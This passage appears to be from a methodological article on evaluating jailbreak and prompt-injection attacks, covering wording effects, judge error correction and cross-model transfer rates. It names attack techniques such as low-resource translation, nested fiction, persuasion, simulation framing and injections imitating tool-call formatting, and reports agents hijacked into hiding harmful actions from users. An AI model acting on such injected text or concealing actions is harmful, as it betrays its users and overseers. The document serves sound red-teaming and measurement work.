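The smaller model looks safer by default and much more vulnerable with the personality. A larger test of Llama 2 7B with 520 requests found nearly the same increase, from 1.5 to 53.9 percent. But on two other collections of requests, the attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a personality, so the effect also depends on the requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the attack's default success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2 to 20 percent and reduced the differences between personalities.

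Role descriptions shared online had similar effects. Across 15 of these used as system prompts, the success rate on Llama 2 13B ranged from 4 percent for a performance engineer to 64 percent for a philosophy tutor. A company that builds a tutoring product on a model can't assume that test results from the default system prompt apply to its product.

Park and colleagues also showed how a single wording can mislead. They wrote ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama 2 13B. The original description of an agreeable personality seemed to make the model safer, with a success rate of 6 percent against the default of 14 percent, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4 percent. All five original descriptions had lower rates than the average of their paraphrases. The order of the personalities stayed the same, however, so the wordings did share a real effect, which the researchers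 could measure once they had several.

### Crossing wordings with models

In a crossed design, every model gets every wording with the same requests. A tester might write eight wordings of a technique and combine each with 50 requests, for 400 responses per model. If each model had its own wordings, a difference between two models could mean only that one got more effective wordings.

The tester first has to decide when two prompts count as versions of the same technique. Kishore, writing about prompts for AI judges, recommends writing six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before the test begins. Paraphrases that are almost identical will hide the effect of wording, while ones that change the task will exaggerate it. For a jailbreak, all the versions should make the same harmful request and use the same basic idea, but could differ in length, tone,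 order and invented details. The tester should write them without trying them on any model in the panel, because tuning them on one model would inflate that model's success rate.

The same design can include system prompts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing eight wordings with three system prompts and 50 requests would take 1,200 responses per model. Messing recommends running a small pilot to estimate how much variance each factor contributes, then using the rest of the budget on the factors that contribute the most.

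Here is one way to report the results, continuing the hypothetical example of Models P and Q:

| Model | Average of eight wordings | Range | Worst wording, retested on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 41% | 22% to 66% | 58% |
| Q | 38% | 34% to 45% | 40% |

The average estimates how well the technique works for someone who words it sensibly but can't test it on the model first. The range shows how much the result depends on the wording. It tends to widen as a tester adds wordings, so readers need to know how many were tested. The last column matters most for an attacker who can try several versions and keep the best one. The two models have similar averages, but P is much more vulnerable to such an attacker.

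To compare two models, the tester can calculate the difference between them for each wording. If one model is more vulnerable with all eight wordings, the ranking probably doesn't depend on wording. If it is more vulnerable with five and less with three, the results don't establish a ranking, even if the margin of error for each wording is small. The tester can also bootstrap a confidence interval for the average difference by resampling both wordings and requests, but with only eight wordings the interval will be rough.

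A tester who reports the share of requests for which at least one wording succeeded should also run a single wording the same number of times, to separate the effect of varying the wording from the effect of making more attempts.

### Does only the best variant matter?

If one of eight wordings works on 66 percent of requests, an attacker can use that one and ignore the rest, so the average across wordings doesn't matter to them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, and agree that papers should keep reporting the best wording. They reply that an attacker can also switch to another wording when the best one fails, so even the best single rate can understate the danger.

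The best rate can also overstate the danger because the tester chose it after seeing the results, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. If eight wordings all have a true success rate of 30 percent, and the tester tries each on a separate random sample of 50 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 39 percent by luck alone.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates performance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the changes that score better. When the systems used 16 test items to choose changes, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The study used ordinary tasks rather than jailbreaks, but the bias should also affect attacks selected in this way.

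As with any tuned attack, the remedy is to test the chosen wording on new requests. For a fixed shortlist of candidates, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting the test items many times, choosing on one part of each split and evaluating on the other, then averaging the results. With a large enough collection of requests, a single split is simpler. The evaluation set still needs to be fairly large. Hu and Tang found that 64 new items removed the average bias from a system's reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

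When testing a panel of models, the tester should make this choice separately for each model and give every model the same number of candidate wordings. Even a confirmed worst case covers only the wordings the tester thought of, and an attacker who keeps searching may find a more effective one.

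## Errors in deciding whether an attack succeeded

In the hypothetical panel, a human or automated judge decided that the jailbreak succeeded on Model C in three of 20 attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 15 percent of harmless responses, it will report about three successes in 20 even if the jailbreak never works. Collecting more responses won't fix this, because the judge will get the same share of them wrong.

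### What each kind of judge gets wrong

The cheapest way to judge an attack is to search the response for refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. This can count an attack as successful when the model only rambles, changes the subject or repeats the question. It can also miss a success when the model apologises and then answers in full. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of a persuasion attack in which phrase matching found no successes on any model, while another judge found success rates of up to 43 percent on GPT models.

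Some testers judge responses with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. Some reuse classifiers built to detect toxic language, but Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a toxic response may not answer the request and that a harmful answer may use neutral language. Other classifiers are trained on examples of successful and failed attacks, and may do worse on responses unlike those examples.

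A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Mu compared six published judges on responses that people had already labelled, using the same general-purpose model for the five judges that needed one. One of the two datasets had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. A judge called JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5 percent. The published figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 labelled successes. Because these errors partly cancelled out, it measured an attack success rate of 26 percent, close to the 22 percent given by the human labels.

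The best of the six, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly counted 3.9 percent of the failed attacks as successes, compared with about 12 percent for JailbreakBench. The JADES team built the other dataset, which could have favoured JADES, but a rival judge's team built this one.

For attacks on agents, software can often check what the agent did, such as whether it sent a file to the attacker. This avoids interpreting the agent's words, but the check covers only outcomes that the tester anticipated, so it would miss an agent that leaked the same data by another route. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, compared an automated judge's verdicts with records of what the agents had done. People agreed with 94 percent of the verdicts in one sample and 98 percent in another. In every disagreement, the judge had reported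 a success although the attack had not had the required effect. An attack did not count as a success if the agent merely read the malicious text.

People usually provide the reference labels, but how they label depends on their instructions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses for compliance, ignoring technical accuracy, so malware that would not run could still count as harmful. The researchers tested four automated judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and most did only slightly better than chance. A classifier from the HarmBench project correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58 percent of Gemma 3 27B's.

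Mu measured an accuracy of 88.3 percent for the same classifier on one dataset. The two results are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. Its result is good evidence that judges are unreliable on difficult responses, but it exaggerates how often judges err in an ordinary test.

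Adding more judges may not help much. In the same study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses.

### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with 50 requests per model. They scored the results with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the average success rates across the three models:

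| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts the request into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translates the response back into English. It was the most successful of the eight attacks when scored by the phrase list and the classifier, but the least successful when scored by the rubric judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Under the rubric, a response with no relevant content counts as a refusal, so the 2.7 percent success rate from the judge doesn't show that the models recognised the requests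 and declined them.

Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual responses, so it is less clear which judge was right about the other attacks. The persuasion attack scored 100 percent on Vicuna with the rubric judge and 18 percent with the classifier. The model that acted as the rubric judge had also written the prompts for this attack, and it may have favoured responses to them. Alternatively, the classifier may have missed real successes. All three judges still ranked Vicuna as the most vulnerable model on average.

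The ranking of attacks also depended on the number and arrangement of attempts, as the reversal between the rewriting and nested-fiction attacks on Vicuna showed. Extra attempts increase the chance of both a real success and a false one recorded by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent.

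In the experiment that sent each unmodified request 100 times to Llama 2, the rubric judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests, which roughly matched an informal check by hand. The classifier did so for 80 percent of the requests, and the phrase list did so for all of them. Measuring a best-of-k rate therefore requires a judge with a very low false positive rate. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on many random attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers accounted for false successes.

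### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) applied different judges to the same attacks and responses. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of known attacks, to collect about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 attack categories. Garak's own judges are mostly simple rules. The researchers compared them with Grok 4.1, which they gave general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

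Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. To find out which was more reliable, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it on 72 percent of responses, and Grok on 89 percent. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another language model, which could share some of Grok's errors. GPT-5.2 itself agreed with a person on 93 percent of 200 responses, and in 10 of its 14 errors it counted a failed attack as a success.

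Garak's own judges did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories. They matched the reference every time in one that tests whether a model will produce known antivirus and spam test strings. A rule that searches for a particular string is hard to improve on when success means that the string appears. In another category, called Misleading, Garak's judges matched the reference only 2 percent of the time, which suggests that the judges and the reference used nearly opposite definitions of success.

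According to Erez and colleagues, a reported success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This margin is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so the rate would shift that far only if all the disagreements went the same way. The margins were the same for all three models, which they take as evidence that judging errors depend more on the attack than on the model. However, they seem to have calculated each margin from all three models' responses combined, which would have made the margins match anyway.

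### How judging errors change the success rate

Let a be the true success rate on a model. T, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a fraction a of all responses, and the judge flags T of them, which adds Ta to the measured rate. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and the judge flags F of those, which adds F(1 − a). The expected measured rate is therefore

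m = Ta + F(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally vulnerable:

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, a | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate, T | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate, F | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate, m | 46% | 60% |

For Model R, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For Model S, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, which misses more successes on Model R and labels more failures as successes on Model S.

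Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judges, from five different companies, rated the response harmful. The paper calls this procedure "a constant rather than a confound" because every target had the same panel. The strict rule should reduce false successes, but the comparison is fair only if the panel also errs at the same rates on each model. If T and F are the same for two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by T − F, so the models stay in the right order but the gap between them shrinks.

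There is evidence that judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful output. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave a lower attack success rate for Claude Haiku (24 percent) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40 percent), while a ChatGPT judge gave a higher rate for Haiku (64 percent) than for Sonnet (36 percent).

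False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If an attack never works, its measured success rate equals the false positive rate. Two models that never gave a harmful answer could score 2 and 8 percent if the false positive rate differed between them, and a reader might conclude that one was four times as vulnerable as the other.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows T and F can solve the formula for the true rate:

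a = (m − F) / (T − F)

For Model R this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), and for Model S it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30). Both equal 0.30 / 0.60, or 50 percent, which is the true rate.

In practice, the tester has to estimate T and F from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

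variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² F(1 − F)/n₀ + a² T(1 − T)/n₁ ] / (T − F)²

n is the number of responses the judge scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge scored 200 independent responses from Model R, and people labelled another 50 failures and 50 successes. The margin of error is then about ±7 points for the measured rate and ±17 points for the corrected rate.

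The correction becomes unstable when T − F is small, because the formula divides by it. If the difference is 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured rate becomes 20 points in the corrected one. If T equals F, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. Chance can also push m below F, which makes the estimate negative. The tester should then report zero, along with the estimate's margin of error.

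Estimating T and F on one model and using them for the whole panel reduces labelling expense, but it can widen a false gap between models. Applying Model R's error rates to Model S would give a corrected rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73 percent, and the false gap between the two models would grow from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a T − F of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the judge was so poor that the 95 percent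 interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

### Blocked, empty and wrong answers

Sometimes there is no answer to judge because a filter returns a blank response or an error message, or the connection times out. A blank response contains no refusal phrase, so a judge that only looks for such phrases would count it as a success. The phrase-matching judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) avoids this by counting provider blocks and error messages as refusals, and by counting a response as a success only if it has at least ten characters.

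How a tester counts blank responses and timeouts can change which provider looks safer. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to each of two providers. Provider 1 gives 20 harmful answers and 30 refusals, and its filter returns 50 blanks. Provider 2 gives 24 harmful answers and 56 refusals, and 20 requests time out.

| Scoring rule | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks and timeouts count as failed attacks | 20% | 24% |
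| Blanks count as failed attacks, timeouts are left out | 20% | 30% |
| Blanks and timeouts are left out | 40% | 30% |
| Blanks and timeouts count as successes | 70% | 44% |

In a test of the whole product, a block by the provider's filter should count as a failed attack, because the user got nothing harmful. If the filter interrupts an answer halfway, the tester should score the part the user received. In a test of the model alone, a block is missing data. Leaving it out can bias the results, because the filter may have removed the most harmful answers. Testing without the filter is better, if the provider allows it.

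A timeout is weak evidence about a provider's safeguards, so the tester should retry the request a fixed number of times and, if it still fails, record it in a separate column. The true attack success rate for Provider 2 is between 24 percent, if every timeout would have been a failed attack, and 44 percent, if every one would have been a success. Harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so they may time out more often. If they do, counting timeouts as failed attacks would make slow providers look safer than they are. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed calls, retries and any output that the judge could not interpret.

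The judge model may also refuse to assess an answer, so Mu used one without the usual safety restrictions. If the software records a refusal by the judge as a failed attack, the success rate could leave out the most harmful answers.

An answer that complies but is wrong is harder to classify. It should count as a success if the tester wants to know whether the safeguards worked, since the model tried to help, but it should count for less or not at all if the tester wants to know how much real danger the answer creates. This choice affects comparisons between strong and weak models, because a weak model that answers every request badly looks completely vulnerable by the first standard and fairly safe by the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research on models that deliberately give false answers that sound harmful, which can lead a judge to report a success. The clearest solution is to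 publish one rate for compliance and another for answers that an expert considers usable.

### Checking the judge on every model

Timm and colleagues published an unusually detailed check of their judge. The judge combined three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attack counted as a success only if the response passed all three. Team members labelled 600 responses from four models. They took 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with roughly equal numbers that the judge had scored as successes and failures, and 200 at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on which attacks rarely worked. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the responses. Team members also reviewed every response on which the judge and the labels disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

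The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successes. Its miss rates were similar on Gemini and Grok, at 24.7 and 23.0 percent, but ranged from 11.4 percent in cybersecurity to 33 percent in biology. These misses could lower the team's count of universal jailbreaks. If a template worked on every biology request and the judge missed a third of the successes, the template's measured success rate would be 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, and missed successes may be part of the reason. However, the best templates may produce clearer answers that the judge misses less often, and ten templates did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3.

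Balancing a sample by the judge's verdict is efficient, but the tester then has to weight the results. In this hypothetical example, the judge scores 1,000 responses from one model, and people label 50 from each group:

| | Judge reported success | Judge reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled by people | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes in the labelled sample | 45 | 5 |
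| Estimated real successes overall | 90 | 90 |

Without weighting, the judge seems to have a T of 90 percent and an F of 10 percent, and the correction formula gives a true success rate of zero. But the 50 labelled failures represent 900 responses, so the five successes among them represent 90 responses. With weighting, the true rate is about 18 percent, T is about 50 percent and F is about 1 percent. Timm and colleagues report error rates for the labelled sample, so the rates for their whole test may differ.

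A tester studying a panel of models could have people label about 100 responses from each model, half of which the judge marked as successful attacks and half as failures. If the judge reported fewer than 50 successes for a model, people should label all of them. The sample should include every type of attack in the test. The labellers should see the original harmful request and the response, but not the model's name or the judge's verdict. Two people should independently label at least a fifth of the responses, because we can't expect a judge to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

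The results should include T, F and their margins of error for each model separately. Fifty real successes are enough to estimate a T of 76 percent to within about 12 percentage points. If attacks almost never succeed on a model, the sample may contain no real successes, so the tester can estimate F but not T. A low measured success rate on that model could mean that the attack failed or that the judge doesn't recognise the model's harmful answers.

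If the judge's error rates differ between models, the tester should correct each model's success rate with its own weighted estimates. Fiedler got steadier results from a method that starts with the success rate in a model's labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge affects the estimate less. If the corrected intervals are too wide to separate two models, the tester should not rank them, however far apart their measured rates are.

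## Measuring transfer from one model to another

A tester who replays a jailbreak from Model A on Model C learns whether that one jailbreak works on C. To measure how well attacks transfer from A (the source model) to C (the target model) in general, the tester needs a collection of attacks that have succeeded on A. The transfer rate is the share of those attacks that also succeed on C when the tester replays them unchanged. A transfer matrix lists this rate for every pair of models on a panel, with a row for each source and a column for each target.

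### Why the diagonal matters

Here is a small hypothetical matrix:

| Attacks found on | Replayed on A | Replayed on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| C | 75% | 60% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each model's rerun rate, the share of successful attacks that work again on the model they came from. Only half of A's attacks work a second time on A, so their 40 percent transfer rate to C means they are almost as effective on C as on A.

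Rerun rates fall below 100 percent because testers keep the attacks that succeeded, and some of those succeeded by luck. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 5 percent chance of working, about 50 will succeed, but only two or three of those 50 will succeed again. Without the rerun rates on the diagonal, a reader could mistake this luck for a failure to transfer. An attack's transfer rate can still exceed its rerun rate if the target is more vulnerable than the source, as happens with C's attacks on A.

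*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested injections that a search algorithm had optimised on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time on that model and 24.7 percent of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, or about 40 percent of the original rate. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2 percent of the time.

### The survey's measures

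In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues start from all the prompts that an attack generates for the source model, including those that failed there. The share of these prompts that succeed on the target is what they call cross-model transferability. Dividing it by the success rate on the source gives the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = success rate on the target / success rate on the source

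Suppose an attack generates 100 prompts and 20 succeed on the source. On the target, 15 of those 20 succeed, and so do 10 of the 80 that failed on the source. The transfer rate is 75 percent, the cross-model transferability is 25 percent and the transfer ratio is 1.25.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on four source models and replayed the prompts on three targets. The attacks' average transfer ratios (success rate on a target divided by success rate on the source) ranged from 0.14 to 2.62, and three were above 1. The survey's explanation is that the source models were probably more capable or better protected than the targets. This may be true, but averaging ratios exaggerates the effect. The attack with the ratio of 2.62 succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time on one source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dividing by such a small number can produce a very large ratio. Its success rate averaged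 11.4 percent on the targets and 26.1 percent on the sources, and dividing the first average by the second gives 0.44. The same calculation puts the other two attacks below 1.

The survey also measures how evenly an attack's success is spread over a panel. If α_i is the success rate on model i, the concentration index is

Σ_i ( α_i / Σ_j α_j )²

The index is 1 if the attack works on only one model, and 1/N if it works equally well on all N models. On ten models, the 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, close to the minimum of 0.10. Readers need the individual success rates as well, because an attack can score this low and still rarely work on several models. One of the attacks that scored 0.16 succeeded at least 91 percent of the time on six models and at most 5 percent on the other four. The index also doesn't measure how often an attack works, so one that succeeded 1 percent of the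 time on every model would score 0.10.

### Replay, adaptation and independent discovery

A transfer rate measures only replay, not adaptation, in which an attacker changes an attack that worked on one model until it works on another. It also excludes cases where two testers independently discover the same technique on different models. Both models are then vulnerable to the technique, but a prompt written for one may still fail on the other.

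*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) took 40 jailbreaks found on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and replayed them unchanged on other models. They succeeded 90 percent of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70 percent on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 15 to 17.5 percent on two Claude models. Because the prompts were fixed, the low rates on Claude do not show whether revised versions would work. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes the same limit to its own results, which came from taking injections by attackers trained against GPT-OSS-20B and replaying them on other models.

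The transfer rate also depends on the target's settings, so each rate is specific to a pair of configurations. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) replayed injections that had succeeded against other models in a public contest to hijack an email assistant. In a sample of 256 replays on gpt-oss-20b, 7.0 percent succeeded. The contest's scenario included two warnings against following instructions in emails, and removing both raised the rate to 25.4 percent.

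### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents in 41 scenarios by planting text in emails, web pages, code and other material. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response hid this from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results reflect the models themselves.

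To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They replayed these on the original 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with reasoning off. Models that can't process images received 2,449 of the attacks. These are some of the success rates:

| Target | Success rate on replay |
|---|---|
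| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

The rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already succeeded on at least one model. They also depend on which models the attacks originally succeeded on. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 of only 44, so the collection consists mainly of attacks that worked on vulnerable models. Each target's rate also includes the attacks that originally succeeded on that target. At least half of Opus's 44 attacks succeeded again on Opus, so they account for about a third or more of its roughly 67 successes. Without them, its rate would be at most about 1.7 percent.

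Transfer rates in the full matrix are very lopsided. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0 percent on Opus. If none of the 276 Qwen attacks succeeded on Opus, the upper bound on the true success rate would be about 1.1 percent. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 fell between those from Opus and Qwen, succeeding more than 10 percent of the time on every other target except Opus, where the rate was 1 to 5 percent.

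Many attacks failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally succeeded against. On the Claude and GPT models, at least 50 percent succeeded again, similar to the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Only 0.5 percent of the original attempts on Opus had succeeded. If all those attempts had been equally good and a few had simply been lucky, about 0.5 percent of the successful ones would have worked again, so the successful attacks must have been much better than typical ones.

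An earlier Gray Swan competition produced a similar matrix. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that rates were highest on the diagonal and that attacks found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred better than others.

### What selection does to these figures

Dziemian and colleagues advise caution because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and because the 50 most active produced about 88 percent of the activity. Although the organisers hid the models' names, participants could also see an attack work on one model and paste the same text into another, which may inflate the transfer rates. The researchers removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the same text could enter the collection from two models, having succeeded on both before the replay began.

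Reuse could especially affect the row for Opus. When a model resists nearly every attack, a participant is likely to try the attacks that worked best on other models, and those attacks will transfer well back to the other models.

The scenarios also differ between rows. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they faced. If the scenarios in which Opus failed were easier to attack on every model, the attacks that broke Opus would transfer at high rates even if their wording was unremarkable. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would remove this problem, but it would leave few Opus attacks in each comparison. Even with all 44 Opus attacks together, the margin of error for a rate near 50 percent is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and it is wider if attacks in the same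 scenario tend to succeed together.

Selection affects the public data even more. The researchers released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Replaying only these attacks on the same closed models should show almost no transfer, because the researchers chose them for having failed there.

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in many settings with only small changes. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks with very similar lists, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. It covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The researchers call it universal, meaning that it spans both scenarios and models.

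This group of attacks is good evidence that one idea can break many models, but it doesn't give a transfer rate. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, changing a few words to suit each case, which is a light form of adaptation. The group contains only successes, so we can't tell how often the same text failed. The attacks also cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models.

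### The same attacks on every model

Giving every model the same attacks avoids many of these selection problems. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 630 attacks, made by pairing each of 18 everyday tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 injected texts. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Success rates ranged from 13 percent on GPT-5 to 43 percent on DeepSeek-R1.

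Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The experiment did not test this conclusion, because all six models received the same fixed set of attacks and none were developed on GPT-5.

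The difference between the two averages follows from the success counts. Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, 71 also succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, so the transfer rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is 71/80, or 89 percent. In total, 273 attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, so the rate in the other direction is 71/273, or 26 percent. When every model is tested with the same attacks, the transfer rate is always higher from the model with fewer successful attacks, provided that at least one attack succeeds against both models.

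It is more useful to ask whether the overlap is larger than chance would produce. If attack success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, the expected number of common successes would be

expected overlap = successes on A × successes on B / number of attacks

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this is 80 × 273 / 630, or about 35, so the observed overlap of 71 is twice what chance predicts. The highest possible overlap is 80, because GPT-5 had only 80 successes. Applying the same calculation to all the published rates gives these averages for each source:

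| Source | Successes out of 630 | Transfer rate | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 27.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 26.8% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 128 | 68.9% | 26.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 24.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 21.4% | 49.5% |

Korgul and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1's attacks transfer poorly, but their transfer rate could not have exceeded 49.5 percent. For every source model, the overlap is far above chance and closer to the maximum than to chance. The matrix has no diagonal, which would compare each model with itself, because the researchers ran the full set only once. They ran a subset of 120 tasks three times and found that the overall success rate hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the same attacks succeeded each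 time.

Attacks that succeed on one model can overlap with those that succeed on another more than chance predicts just because some kinds of attack work better on every model. In TRAP, 77 of GPT-5's 80 successes and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273 involved buttons rather than links. If half of the 630 attacks used buttons, the expected overlap is 77 × 191 / 315 for buttons plus 3 × 82 / 315 for links, or about 47. Accounting for this feature removes about a third of the excess over chance, and other features, such as the website, could explain more.

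Russinovich made a similar comparison with the email injections. Of 1,537 replays, 105 succeeded on gpt-oss-20b and 117 on Qwen3-30B. Sixty-two succeeded on both, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Between 90 and 97 percent of the successes on each model came from a single class of attack, which imitates the formatting of conversation turns or tool calls. If this class made up a third of the replays and contained every success, the expected overlap would be 24. That is still well below 62, so attacks within the class that work on one model seem more likely to work on the other.

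### Whether robust models reveal deeper weaknesses

Dziemian and colleagues argue that attacks strong enough to break a robust model transfer so widely because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They think attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies that fail on better-protected ones. They may be right, but a much simpler explanation predicts the same pattern.

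Imagine that attacks differ only in strength, s, and models only in threshold, t. There is just one kind of weakness, and every model has it to some degree. The probability that an attack succeeds depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t))

Now take 1,000 attacks of three strengths and try each once on a vulnerable model with a threshold of 2 and a robust model with a threshold of 5:

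| Strength | Number of attacks | Success rate on the vulnerable model | Success rate on the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 160 | 73% | 12% |
| 6 | 40 | 98% | 73% |

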